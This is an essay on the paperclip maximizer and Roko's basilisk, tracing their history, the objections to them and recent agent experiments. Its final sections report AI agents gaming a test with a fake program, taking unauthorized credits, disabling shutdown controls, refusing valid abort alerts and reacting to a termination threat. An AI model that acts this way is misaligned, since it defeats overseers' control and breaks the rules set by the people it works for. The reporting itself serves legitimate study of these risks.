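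Charles Stross used the paperclip example itself later that month, at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. In his talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, he argued that corporations are very slow artificial intelligences that societies have lived with for centuries. He described two of Musk's companies this way, calling Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX a maximizer of cargo in orbit. Boing Boing (2017) summarized part of the talk as a claim that business leaders fear computers because they project onto them the companies they only nominally control.

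People who repeated the idea often changed it. In Stross's version, Tesla makes money so that it can make more batteries, so profit is a means, like steel and electricity in Bostrom's story. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* credits Stross but treats shareholder value as the final goal, like Bostrom's paperclips. O'Reilly worries less about financial software that fails than about software that works properly while "maximizing the wrong function". If shareholder value is the final goal, changing what investors reward might help a lot, but it would help less with a company whose final goal is making batteries.

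Writers were still taking up the comparison between corporations and paperclip maximizers years later. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, brought it to readers interested in education, and wrote that Stross's essay "rearranges the furniture in your head". Nielsen (2026), in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, quotes the technology and culture writer Nicholas Carr, who claims that the story works better as a fable, and that it is "not really about AIs making paperclips" but about people making AIs. In Carr's version, AI is the paperclip, and the people building it use up the world's resources.

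These versions keep much of the original. A company can hurt people without hating them, and whatever it sells, it has reasons to acquire money and influence and to fight rules that would change its aims. A company is also a better example for most readers because they have dealt with one.

They leave out the superintelligence. Bostrom had ruled out corporations by name in 2003, arguing that they are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects and do much worse than individual people in many fields. A company depends on employees who can quit and customers who can go elsewhere, and courts can dissolve it. Within days of Stross's talk, a commenter in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018) made a similar objection, writing that corporations adapt to the economy and society they operate in, while the paperclip maximizer has an arbitrary goal that outside feedback cannot change.

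This changes what people should do about the problem. If corporations are the maximizers, governments already have tools such as taxes, liability and competition law, and the main difficulty is political. Those tools would probably fail against an AI that can outwit the people who use them. Someone could easily hold both worries, thinking that companies are slow maximizers and that some of them are about to build a fast one. Chiang's remark about a devil is about why certain rich people fear AI, and he could be right about them even if the danger is real.

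### September 2026

Journalists were still telling the story after AI had become part of everyday life. On September 4, 2026, Warren recommended *Universal Paperclips* in the games magazine Killscreen as a 2017 joke that "plays differently now". On September 12, IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) introduced the thought experiment by saying that an AI needn't be evil, because some "might just want to make office equipment". About eight hours later, Amprazis (2026) told it in Greek in *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες*, starting from the same point. The wider debate about extinction that month may explain the timing. The Greek article could also be a rewrite of the English one, which would make the two weaker evidence of independent interest.

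Before telling the story, Amprazis had to explain that AI is more than the chatbots most of his readers use and can also run production lines. Chen didn't need to explain this in 2014, when few readers had an AI of their own to compare with the one in the story.

In October, Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argued that the paperclip example reveals less about AI than about human intuitions and fears. In November, Kotzer's *Universal Paperclips Creator Blends Scrabble And Strategy In Towers Of Babble* (2026) reviewed a word game by Lantz. Nine years after the paperclip game came out, the headline still identified him as its creator.

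### Why the paperclip lasted

The paperclip image has spread among people who reject Bostrom's argument or have never heard it. Any explanation is conjecture, but there are some clues.

The essay in Vice attributes the paperclip's popularity to its mixture of the mundane and the horrifying, since razing the universe for something so silly shows how far an AI's values might be from ours. That is plausible, and a slightly strange story may well be easier to remember than an ordinary one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Musk's strawberries and Urban's handwriting robot have the same mixture and neither became a symbol, even though Musk is one of the most famous people in the world.

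By the time Musk told his story in 2017, LessWrong's users had been joking about paperclips for years, Bostrom had put them in a successful book, and Microsoft had accidentally supplied a mascot. Lantz's game then let a very large number of people play as the machine. A paperclip is also much easier to draw than Minsky's Riemann hypothesis machine, and it is easy to photograph or put on clothing. The game's website sells T-shirts.

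The paperclip may also have lasted because few people care about paperclips, so writers can easily replace them with whatever worries them. Stross substituted batteries, a writer for O'Reilly substituted shareholder value and Carr substituted AI. They could all use Bostrom's story without sharing his fear of superintelligence. Strawberries would have suited Carr's argument just as well, but readers would have needed the reference explained.

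## What is Roko's basilisk, and how did it come to stand for fear of AI?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might one day exist but did too little to help create it. A LessWrong user named Roko posted it on July 23, 2010. Writers often mention it alongside the paperclip maximizer, but the two have little in common. The paperclip maximizer kills people because it has no interest in them, while Roko's AI punishes people because it wants what is best for humanity.

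### The argument, step by step

Roko's readers shared a lot of background. Some of them gave money to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), which hoped to build a superintelligence that would be good for people. Yudkowsky had proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He had also proposed timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice for cases where one party can predict what another will do.

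Yudkowsky's theory is meant for problems like one that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A player sees a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the opaque box leave with $990,000 on average, and players who take both leave with $11,000. The argument for taking both is that the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Yudkowsky's theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because the predictor will probably have put the million there for the sort of player who makes that choice.

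In Roko's argument the AI is the player, and people who live before it are the predictor.

1. People eventually build a benevolent superintelligence. About 150,000 people die every day and it could save many of them, so the sooner it arrives, the better.
2. People who live before the AI could hasten its arrival by giving money to the project.
3. The AI can't reach back in time to make them give. They can, however, think about what it will do and act on what they expect.
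4. If they expect it to punish those who held back, they will give more. An AI that punishes would therefore arrive earlier than one that forgives, just as the player who takes one box ends up richer.
5. The benevolent AI reasons the same way and commits itself to punishing people, although the punishment comes too late to change anything.
6. The threat works only on people who have thought of it. Anybody who has never heard the argument is safe, and anybody who has followed it this far has become a target.

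The last step explains the name. In European legend a basilisk kills with a glance, and in David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT* the basilisk is an image that destroys the mind of whoever sees it. A commenter on Roko's post noticed the similarity, and another LessWrong user came up with the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

Since its targets might be long dead, the AI would punish simulations of them. This should frighten only people who think, as Yudkowsky does, that an exact enough copy of a person's mind is that person. Roko wrote only about potential donors who knew of existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income, though in most retellings everyone who hears the argument is at risk. He guessed that the least generous half of the people already working to reduce such risks might suffer, while those who ignored the problem would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty".

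Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in 2015 that Roko offered the scenario as a reason not to build an AI of this kind, although many people believe Roko wanted to frighten readers into donating. Roko's comments under the post support Bensinger. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account on a website that debunks pseudoscience, Roko wrote there that the institute should replace Yudkowsky's proposed goal with one under which the AI couldn't use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to help.

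But the post offered worried donors a way out, which Bensinger's account omits. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. On the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and donate the money. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing this.

### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources and couldn't make it exist any earlier, so it has no reason to punish anyone. *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's own account of the affair, reports that commenters on the site raised this objection at the time. The objection is enough for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who would take only one needs a further reason to dismiss the threat, because thinking "it is too late to matter" is what costs players the million dollars.

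Another reason the AI would not carry out its threat is that people are very bad at predicting a superintelligence. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem flipped a coin, players who took one box would average $500,000 and players who took both would average $501,000, so taking both would be the better choice even under Yudkowsky's theory. Taking one box makes sense only if the predictor can tell the two kinds of player apart. Nobody in 2010 could inspect the design of an AI that didn't exist, so people's fears could not depend on whether it would really punish them. The AI would get whatever help those fears produced either way, and it would save resources by not carrying out the threat.

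Yudkowsky made a similar point on Reddit in 2014, arguing that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He also argued that an AI that could influence people through their expectations would prefer to have people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out.

People can also refuse to give in, since threatening someone who never gives in is a waste of effort. Yudkowsky argued that rational agents should make beneficial bargains but ignore blackmail. In a discussion of another problem, he gave the example of two people who have $10 to split. One demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair and agrees to the demand slightly less than five times in six. The person demanding $6 then gets a little under $5 on average, which is no better than asking for a fair share. This answer is less settled than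 the one about prediction because, as LessWrong acknowledges, nobody has proved that a complete decision theory would resist every kind of blackmail.

Roko's first premise is also a problem for his argument. An AI that does what people would want on reflection presumably wouldn't torture them, because people don't want that. Yudkowsky put the chance that a friendly AI would do so at about zero, and added that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one.

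RationalWiki lists further conditions the story depends on, including that the AI could reconstruct a dead person's mind from data that no longer exists and would have no better use for its computers. Each condition makes the story more detailed and less probable. If it depended on ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all ten being true would be about one in a thousand. The writer Charles Stross objected that any particular person living today would contribute little to an AI that improves itself repeatedly. He compared punishing such people to blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

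### Pascal's wager

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should devote themselves to God even if they doubt that God exists, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The basilisk argument is similar, with a small chance of a terrible punishment outweighing a large but bearable sacrifice. But Roko offered donors only a way to avoid punishment, with no reward.

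The usual objection to Pascal's wager also works against Roko's argument. There may be many possible gods, and one of them may punish exactly the people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, somebody who helps an AI out of fear may meet a different one that hates its makers, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which tortures the last few human beings. Someone who has no idea which machine is likelier can't use the wager to decide what to do. In 2020, Roko accepted both the comparison with Pascal and the objection.

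The basilisk is a weaker argument than Pascal's wager because people would have to build the AI, whereas God exists or doesn't regardless of what they do. If everyone ignored the threat, the AI would not get the help that the threat was supposed to produce.

### The ban

Yudkowsky replied the day after the post and told Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He wrote that a blackmailing superintelligence could have a motive to carry out its threat only if someone thought about it in enough detail, and that it takes a clever person to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought". Within hours he had deleted the post and the discussion. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that one person at the institute had terrible nightmares about the idea.

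An outsider who read this could reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk. He denied it in 2014, saying he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right. He said he had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that harms its readers would publish it, and had worried that some unknown variant might work. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since nobody stood to gain from reading it. He gave this explanation four years later, but it fits part of his original reply, in which he doubted that anyone knew enough detail to be in danger. He also called the deletion "a huge mistake".

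Yudkowsky forbade further discussion, and the ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators removed whole strings of comments, many of them refutations, so people frightened by the idea struggled to find out what was wrong with it. Some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, because RationalWiki was almost the only site that discussed it. One user who objected to the censorship threatened to write to right-wing bloggers every time a moderator deleted a post, hoping to get harmful regulation passed and make a global catastrophe slightly more likely.

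Roko left LessWrong and deleted everything he had written there. When he came back briefly a few months later, he said he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas" and put the probability involved at about one in 500, which he didn't consider very small.

### From a deleted post to a pop star's video

The ban made the basilisk famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, writing of the forum's users, "Yes they really do believe that." A user in a 2022 LessWrong thread, *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama*, recalled that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results at the time, so every journalist who looked up LessWrong found the basilisk and wrote about it. The user had an obvious reason to blame RationalWiki, but a critical website was bound to be the main source while LessWrong's own members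 couldn't discuss the subject.

People were already mocking LessWrong as a kind of church. In June 2014 a commenter in the MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* accused LessWrong users of worshiping leaders, scriptures and "techno-Gods". On July 17, *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Despite the headline, Auerbach didn't think the basilisk was likely to appear, but he thought that people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory might have made themselves vulnerable to this sort of blackmail. He also wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the basilisk argument required, but he didn't show how many did. The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk that November.

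In 2015 the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for "Flesh Without Blood". She explained that the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. Three years later Elon Musk thought of the same pun and contacted Grimes, who said he was the first person to understand the joke. They began a relationship, which gave outlets that would not normally have covered decision theory a reason to explain it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* began with the legendary serpent and went on to discuss the singularity. The television comedy *Silicon Valley* also used the basilisk, with a programmer who works on AI because he fears "our digital overlords".

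### How many people believed it?

The best evidence about LessWrong's readers comes from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which was open to anyone who followed LessWrong or the blogs that grew out of it. The organizer included a section on the basilisk to end speculation.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you know what the thought experiment is? | Yes 73.2% (1,521 people); only heard of it 7.6% (158); no 19.2% (398) |
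| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes 5.1% (75); yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons 23.1% (339); no 71.8% (1,055) |
| Are thought experiments like this dangerous? | No 53.4% (809); yes, because they make everyone involved look foolish 16.7% (253); yes, for social reasons such as use by a cult 12.8% (194); yes, for decision-theory reasons 4.2% (63); yes, for both social and decision-theory reasons 9% (136); yes, for other reasons 3.6% (54) |
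| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | Yes 8.8% (142); yes, but I worry about everything 11.8% (189); no 79.4% (1,275) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes 1.8% (29); yes, but I worry about everything 3.7% (60); no 94.5% (1,522) |

Of the 75 people who called the argument correct, eight had said earlier that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only about 36, or roughly one in forty of those who answered, thought that such ideas were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, as someone who feared the AI's punishment should. The answers of the 339 people who chose the qualified yes are harder to interpret. They may have thought that the reasoning was valid but that the situation it describes would never arise.

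Of the 804 people who had worried at all, 711 said that their longest spell had lasted an hour or less. Thirteen had worried for a month or more, a few of them for years. RationalWiki concluded from the anxiety question that concern in the community was "non-negligible", which is fair if it means that the idea distressed some people, but would be misleading as a description of what LessWrong's readers generally believed.

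The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong's readers as a whole. Anyone who left the community because the basilisk upset them probably never saw the survey. The organizer also regretted not including an absurd control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. A few percent of people will say yes to almost anything in a poll, so without a control nobody can tell how many of the 75 were joking or careless. The survey was also taken in 2016, so it can't show what people thought in July 2010, when the argument was new and its refutations were disappearing.

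The answers also bear on two accusations. Auerbach quoted a friend's remark that belief in the basilisk may be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but the difference was much larger for respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Other critics suspected MIRI of profiting from the fear. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but they gave a total of only $6,601, about 5% of the donations that respondents reported. The organizer thought that people who can worry about the basilisk are also likely to worry about AI in general and to donate for that reason.

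### A god in the machine

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the affair as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who don't consider them religious. Singler looks at what the argument owes to older religious reasoning and how the community reacted to it, and suggests that expecting the singularity to arrive as a being with its own intentions is also a form of implicit religion. This is notable because LessWrong's members wanted to perfect human rationality and treated religion as its opposite, and because most people consider AI research secular.

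The basilisk fits this description very well, with an all-powerful judge, an afterlife, a hell, and a demand for money. RationalWiki advised puzzled readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" (bargains between parties who can only predict each other) with "prayer".

The paperclip maximizer fits the religious comparison less well. It is as powerful as a god, but it doesn't judge people or care whether they believe in it. An argument's resemblance to religion also doesn't show whether the argument is sound. Singler's analysis is about a community and the stories it told, so someone could accept all of it and still ask whether a superintelligence would be hard to control.

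### Ziz LaSota

The basilisk returned to the news in 2025, when members of the Zizians, a small group named after Ziz LaSota, faced allegations of serious violence. Al-Sibai, in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, reported that LaSota's adherents had allegedly killed a US Border Patrol agent. *The New York Times* reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk, and quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to torture "by a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s".

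LaSota feared that unfriendly AIs would punish somebody for trying to save the world. Roko had described nearly the reverse, a friendly AI that would punish people who did too little to save it.

The reporting shows that the idea mattered to LaSota, but not that it led anybody to violence. The basilisk was one of several unusual beliefs in the story. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which introduces Evan Ratliff's report for *Wired*, lists it with timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism". Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the same community, pointed to a different idea in the *Times*. She thought that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody already goes part of the way toward the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

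### Two arguments that people treat as one

Salamon's remark concerns the case for AI catastrophe, which is separate from the basilisk. None of the six steps in that case involves a threat, a punishment or a copy of anyone's mind. Roko's story takes place after people have succeeded in building an AI that cares about them, whereas the case for catastrophe is about what happens if they fail. Refuting the basilisk therefore does not affect the case for catastrophe.

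In 2014, *Slate* published both Auerbach's article on the basilisk and an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The excerpt, which was about how intelligence relates to goals, ran under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The MetaFilter thread *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014) linked to it two months after Auerbach's article appeared. A casual reader of *Slate* that year would have met two frightening ideas about superintelligence and had little reason to think they came from different arguments. Scholars could treat Bostrom's case on its own, as Brundage (2015) did in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*.

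Critics have continued to link the basilisk to fear of AI. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quoted the software commentator Carl Brown, who connects the basilisk to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI extinction that Yudkowsky co-wrote. Brown points readers to copies of Roko's post and the discussion so that they can see "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". He concedes that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but he thinks it still shows how much power they attribute to a superintelligence.

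Brown has a point about power, since both arguments assume a machine far more capable than people, and anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible can dismiss both. But the other argument doesn't depend on the basilisk. RationalWiki made a narrower and better criticism, that LessWrong's leading writers rejected the basilisk while defending almost all of its premises. That is a fair challenge to their views on decision theory, personal identity and how to weigh tiny probabilities, and Roko was making a similar one. A person can hold ordinary views on all three and still worry that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence.

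Yudkowsky had a part in both stories, and his 2010 reply may be a reason to trust his judgment less. But it is no reason to doubt people who reached similar conclusions independently.

LessWrong's own article connects the episode to Peter Hurford's warning that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" and that promoting several strange ideas at once makes listeners dismiss them all. The article also cites Ozy Frantz's reply that looking strange can attract people who are open to new ideas. The 253 survey respondents who considered such thought experiments dangerous because they make everyone look foolish seem to have shared Hurford's concern.

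Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the basilisk as "basically a meme" for mocking LessWrong or tech geeks in general, and says it relies on at least four premises nearly unique to LessWrong. By September 2026 the mockery had spread to more groups. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) opens with the basilisk and attributes its popularity to rationalists, futurists, effective altruists and "tech-industry guys", whom it calls the "most exhausting humans who ever lived".

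## Which objections misread the example, and which survive a correct reading?

Many objections to the paperclip maximizer fail because they mistake a stylized example for a prediction. Other critics accept it as an example but doubt the assumptions behind it.

### Would anybody ask for paperclips?

Popular retellings encourage the simplest objection, which is that nobody would tell a superintelligence to make paperclips. Readers of the IFLScience headline about an AI "designed to make paperclips" can fairly reply that its designers should have given it another job.

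This objection is correct about what engineers will do, and Yudkowsky makes the same point when he complains about the popular version. But the argument needs only a goal that uses resources and doesn't account for people. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a more ordinary example, maximizing a company's revenue. An AI with that goal might make money for the company for a while and then, once it had enough influence, pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society. Somebody could well give an AI that goal. A critic therefore has to show that realistic goals are safer than maximizing paperclips, not just different from it.

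### Is the danger in the wording?

Another common reading is that the danger comes from careless instructions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual argument about misaligned AI in five steps. The first is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as in the story of King Midas. In a later step, people notice that the AI isn't doing what they intended, which the paper also attributes to the faulty specification. This describes one half of the argument fairly but leaves out mislearned goals, which better wording would not prevent.

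Today's language models cope well with careless orders. Thorstad tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without creating "unnecessary harm".

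A model's answer in one conversation may not match what it would do. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it. Still, the answer counts against the picture of a machine that takes every word literally because it has no other guide to what people mean, though not against the possibility of mislearned goals, since an AI can understand an order perfectly and not be motivated to carry it out.

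### Is the story a forecast?

Scientific American presented the paperclip maximizer as an answer to how fears about AI are "supposed to play out". Readers who take it that way will naturally want to know who builds the factory and why nobody turns the AI off.

Skeptics may also object that an AI apocalypse depends on a long chain of conditions, any one of which could fail. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of skeptical arguments, calls this objection incorrect because AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. This is a weak answer, because we can't infer from the harm AI does now that every later condition will be met.

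A better answer separates the details of the story from the steps of the argument. If the story were a forecast, each detail would make it less likely, as each extra condition does for the basilisk. But the argument doesn't need most of the details. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that MIRI first published on its website, makes the argument without relying on a paperclip factory. It claims that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely behave as if it has goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal.

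That is still a chain of claims, though a shorter one. Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41% chance. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less confident in catastrophe than in any single claim, but not a reason to ignore a possibility of that size.

### Could a machine be that clever and that stupid?

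The best-known objection is that an AI clever enough to conquer the world would know that people didn't want it to. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that such scenarios require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had published a more technical version in 2014, about an imaginary AI that has to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip, even though it knows this contradicts everything its makers ever said about happiness. Loosemore argued that a system that noticed such contradictions and ignored them would make similar blunders in everything else it did, so it would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

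Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's objection in a 2013 LessWrong post, arguing that the AI would know what people wanted but wouldn't care. Understanding what someone wants doesn't require wanting to provide it, as con artists show. Bostrom gave the same reply in *Superintelligence*, writing that the AI may understand what its programmers meant, but its final goal is whatever they wrote in the code. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI applied the idea to paperclips, arguing that an AI trained to maximize paperclip production may want clips for their own sake and keep making them even though it understands that people want it to stop.

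Bensinger's reply answers Pinker, whose objection is about misunderstanding. It is less effective against Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote as saying, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". Answering her requires explaining why an AI would come to understand human values without adopting them.

In the older explanation, programmers write a goal into a simple early system that can't yet understand human wishes. By the time it can, it is powerful and protects the goal it already has. Language models have reversed this order. They already understand ordinary instructions, and no one has yet built a superintelligence, so developers have a chance to train them to do what people mean.

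One commenter on the LessWrong post *varieties of doom* thought Bostrom's words implied that AIs would probably not understand the goals people give them until they were superintelligent, but others thought the quoted sentence was bad evidence for that. The dispute matters because Bensinger's reply is much stronger if an AI's goal is already fixed by the time it understands what people meant.

For today's systems, the reply has to assume that training on human wishes can still leave an AI with a different goal, such as passing the test. This happens on a small scale. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a study of AI models working as system administrators, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini understood its task but failed to compile a database program. It then read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass.

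Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko found something similar in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), when they gave AI agents office tasks in which a shortcut usually broke the rules. They reviewed 83 cases in which an agent took the shortcut to finish its task, and in 69 the agent had already opened the relevant policy or a document describing the limits. The agents may not have taken in what they opened, but misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of these cases.

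Bensinger's reply therefore describes something real, but the agents still gave some weight to people's wishes and were trying too hard to finish a job someone had given them. A fake database program is also far from a machine that understands everything people value and gives it no weight.

### One goal, pursued without limit

The paperclip maximizer has a single goal and always does whatever produces the most clips. Literal readings aside, this assumption fits real systems least well.

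Grace points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees, and a cleverer one might also control the windows. One that came close to maximizing would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire for the same purpose. Most useful systems could be much less goal-directed than that. She imagines an AI that plans and forecasts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never invents a technology for manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't the kind of behavior it learned.

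Customers may prefer AI systems that don't maximize a goal. If maximizers do terrible things when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also do annoying things when the stakes are small, and buyers will notice. Employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to workers who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Short-term goals also give an AI little reason to gather resources, as with the paperclip machine that had only 15 days.

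One reply is that inconsistent agents have reasons to become more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade it prefers. Someone can trade it a banana for its pear, then an apple for the banana, then a pear for the apple. The agent ends up with the pear it started with and three cents less. An agent that noticed this would want to fix its preferences. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2021) defends a version of this reply and counts the agent's own incentive to reform as one of the main ways the pressure toward consistency could act.

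But pressure toward consistency doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences will become consistent. In 2022 Grace gave the example of an agent that likes apples better than bananas, bananas exactly as much as oranges, oranges better than pears, and pears better than apples. It notices that its preference between oranges and pears is unstable, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. Now it likes apples better than bananas, bananas better than oranges, oranges as much as pears, and pears better than apples, so it is as inconsistent as before.

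Some measurements suggest that today's models are far from consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. If a model answers wrongly 20 times, its error is mostly bias when it chooses the same wrong answer each time and mostly variance when the wrong answers are scattered among the options. The share of error due to variance, from 0 to 1, measures how erratic the failures are. A paperclip maximizer would score close to 0, because it fails people in the same way every time.

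The researchers tested Anthropic and OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors became. Larger models were steadier on easy questions but often no steadier, or even less steady, on hard ones. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

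The finding is limited evidence about goals, because varied behavior can serve a fixed aim. Two good chess players will choose different moves in the same position although both want to win. The researchers also found that combining several attempts made the errors less erratic, which anyone running an important system can do. They concluded that research on badly specified goals and on AIs that game their rewards becomes relatively more important, so they weren't dismissing alignment.

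The other strong reply is that the danger reduced by training models to imitate human writing could return as developers rely more on rewards. Models that mostly imitate people will tend to have roughly human aims, but developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. AI Frontiers compares this with the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing itself and often chose moves that looked alien to people. The same article warns that even AIs with fairly human goals could be dangerous, since people compete for scarce resources and fight wars over them.

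### What happens when researchers test for it

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether language models show the behaviors that instrumental convergence predicts. In one early experiment, models solving simple math problems often sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down. A later analysis attributed much of this sabotage to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite that analysis and designed *Instrumental Choices* to avoid the problem.

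Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service, and it can either ask for more money or take another team's credits without permission. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or overriding a maintenance pause. The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer afterward, so the main results didn't depend on what the models said about themselves.

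The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between task versions are more informative than the average rate.

| Change to the task | Change in the share of runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 points |
| The rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 points |
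| The rules on the shortcut are vague | +4.8 points |
| Success becomes critical | 0.0 points |
| An existential threat is added to the critical stakes | −0.5 points |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it no longer helps | −7.6 points, compared with a permitted shortcut that helps |

The last row supports part of Bostrom's idea, since agents used a permitted shortcut less when it did nothing for their task. The first row is harder to interpret because agents finished 98.9% of the tasks while the official procedure worked, so even a pure maximizer would have had little to gain by cheating. The real test is the version with the procedure blocked, where agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, or about 18%. A maximizer that could use the shortcut would have done so nearly every time. Some of the agents may have failed to find it, but others plainly declined. When the procedure for the budget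 task was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Azarm and colleagues looked for a broader range of behavior in *SysAdmin*. They counted an agent as seeking power if it tried to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task required. For example, an agent asked to set up secure logins would count if it also gave itself permanent access to the machine. Seven models each worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all.

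An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rate ranged from zero for one of the Grok models to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers thought that some of Gemini's score reflected confusion, because it kept starting later tasks that nobody had assigned yet. Warning the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests didn't increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 2% of tasks without the threat and 1% with it.

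Other problems were more common. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of security alerts that told it to abandon its work, even though they carried the right code. Its stated reason was that the alerts seemed to be a trick, since they arrived as ordinary user messages. A careful human administrator might have done the same, though the refusals resemble the resistance to changed goals that Bostrom predicted. Claude's behavior under the termination threat is closer to self-preservation. It noticed that it was at 69%, went back to repair earlier tasks, and said openly what it was doing.

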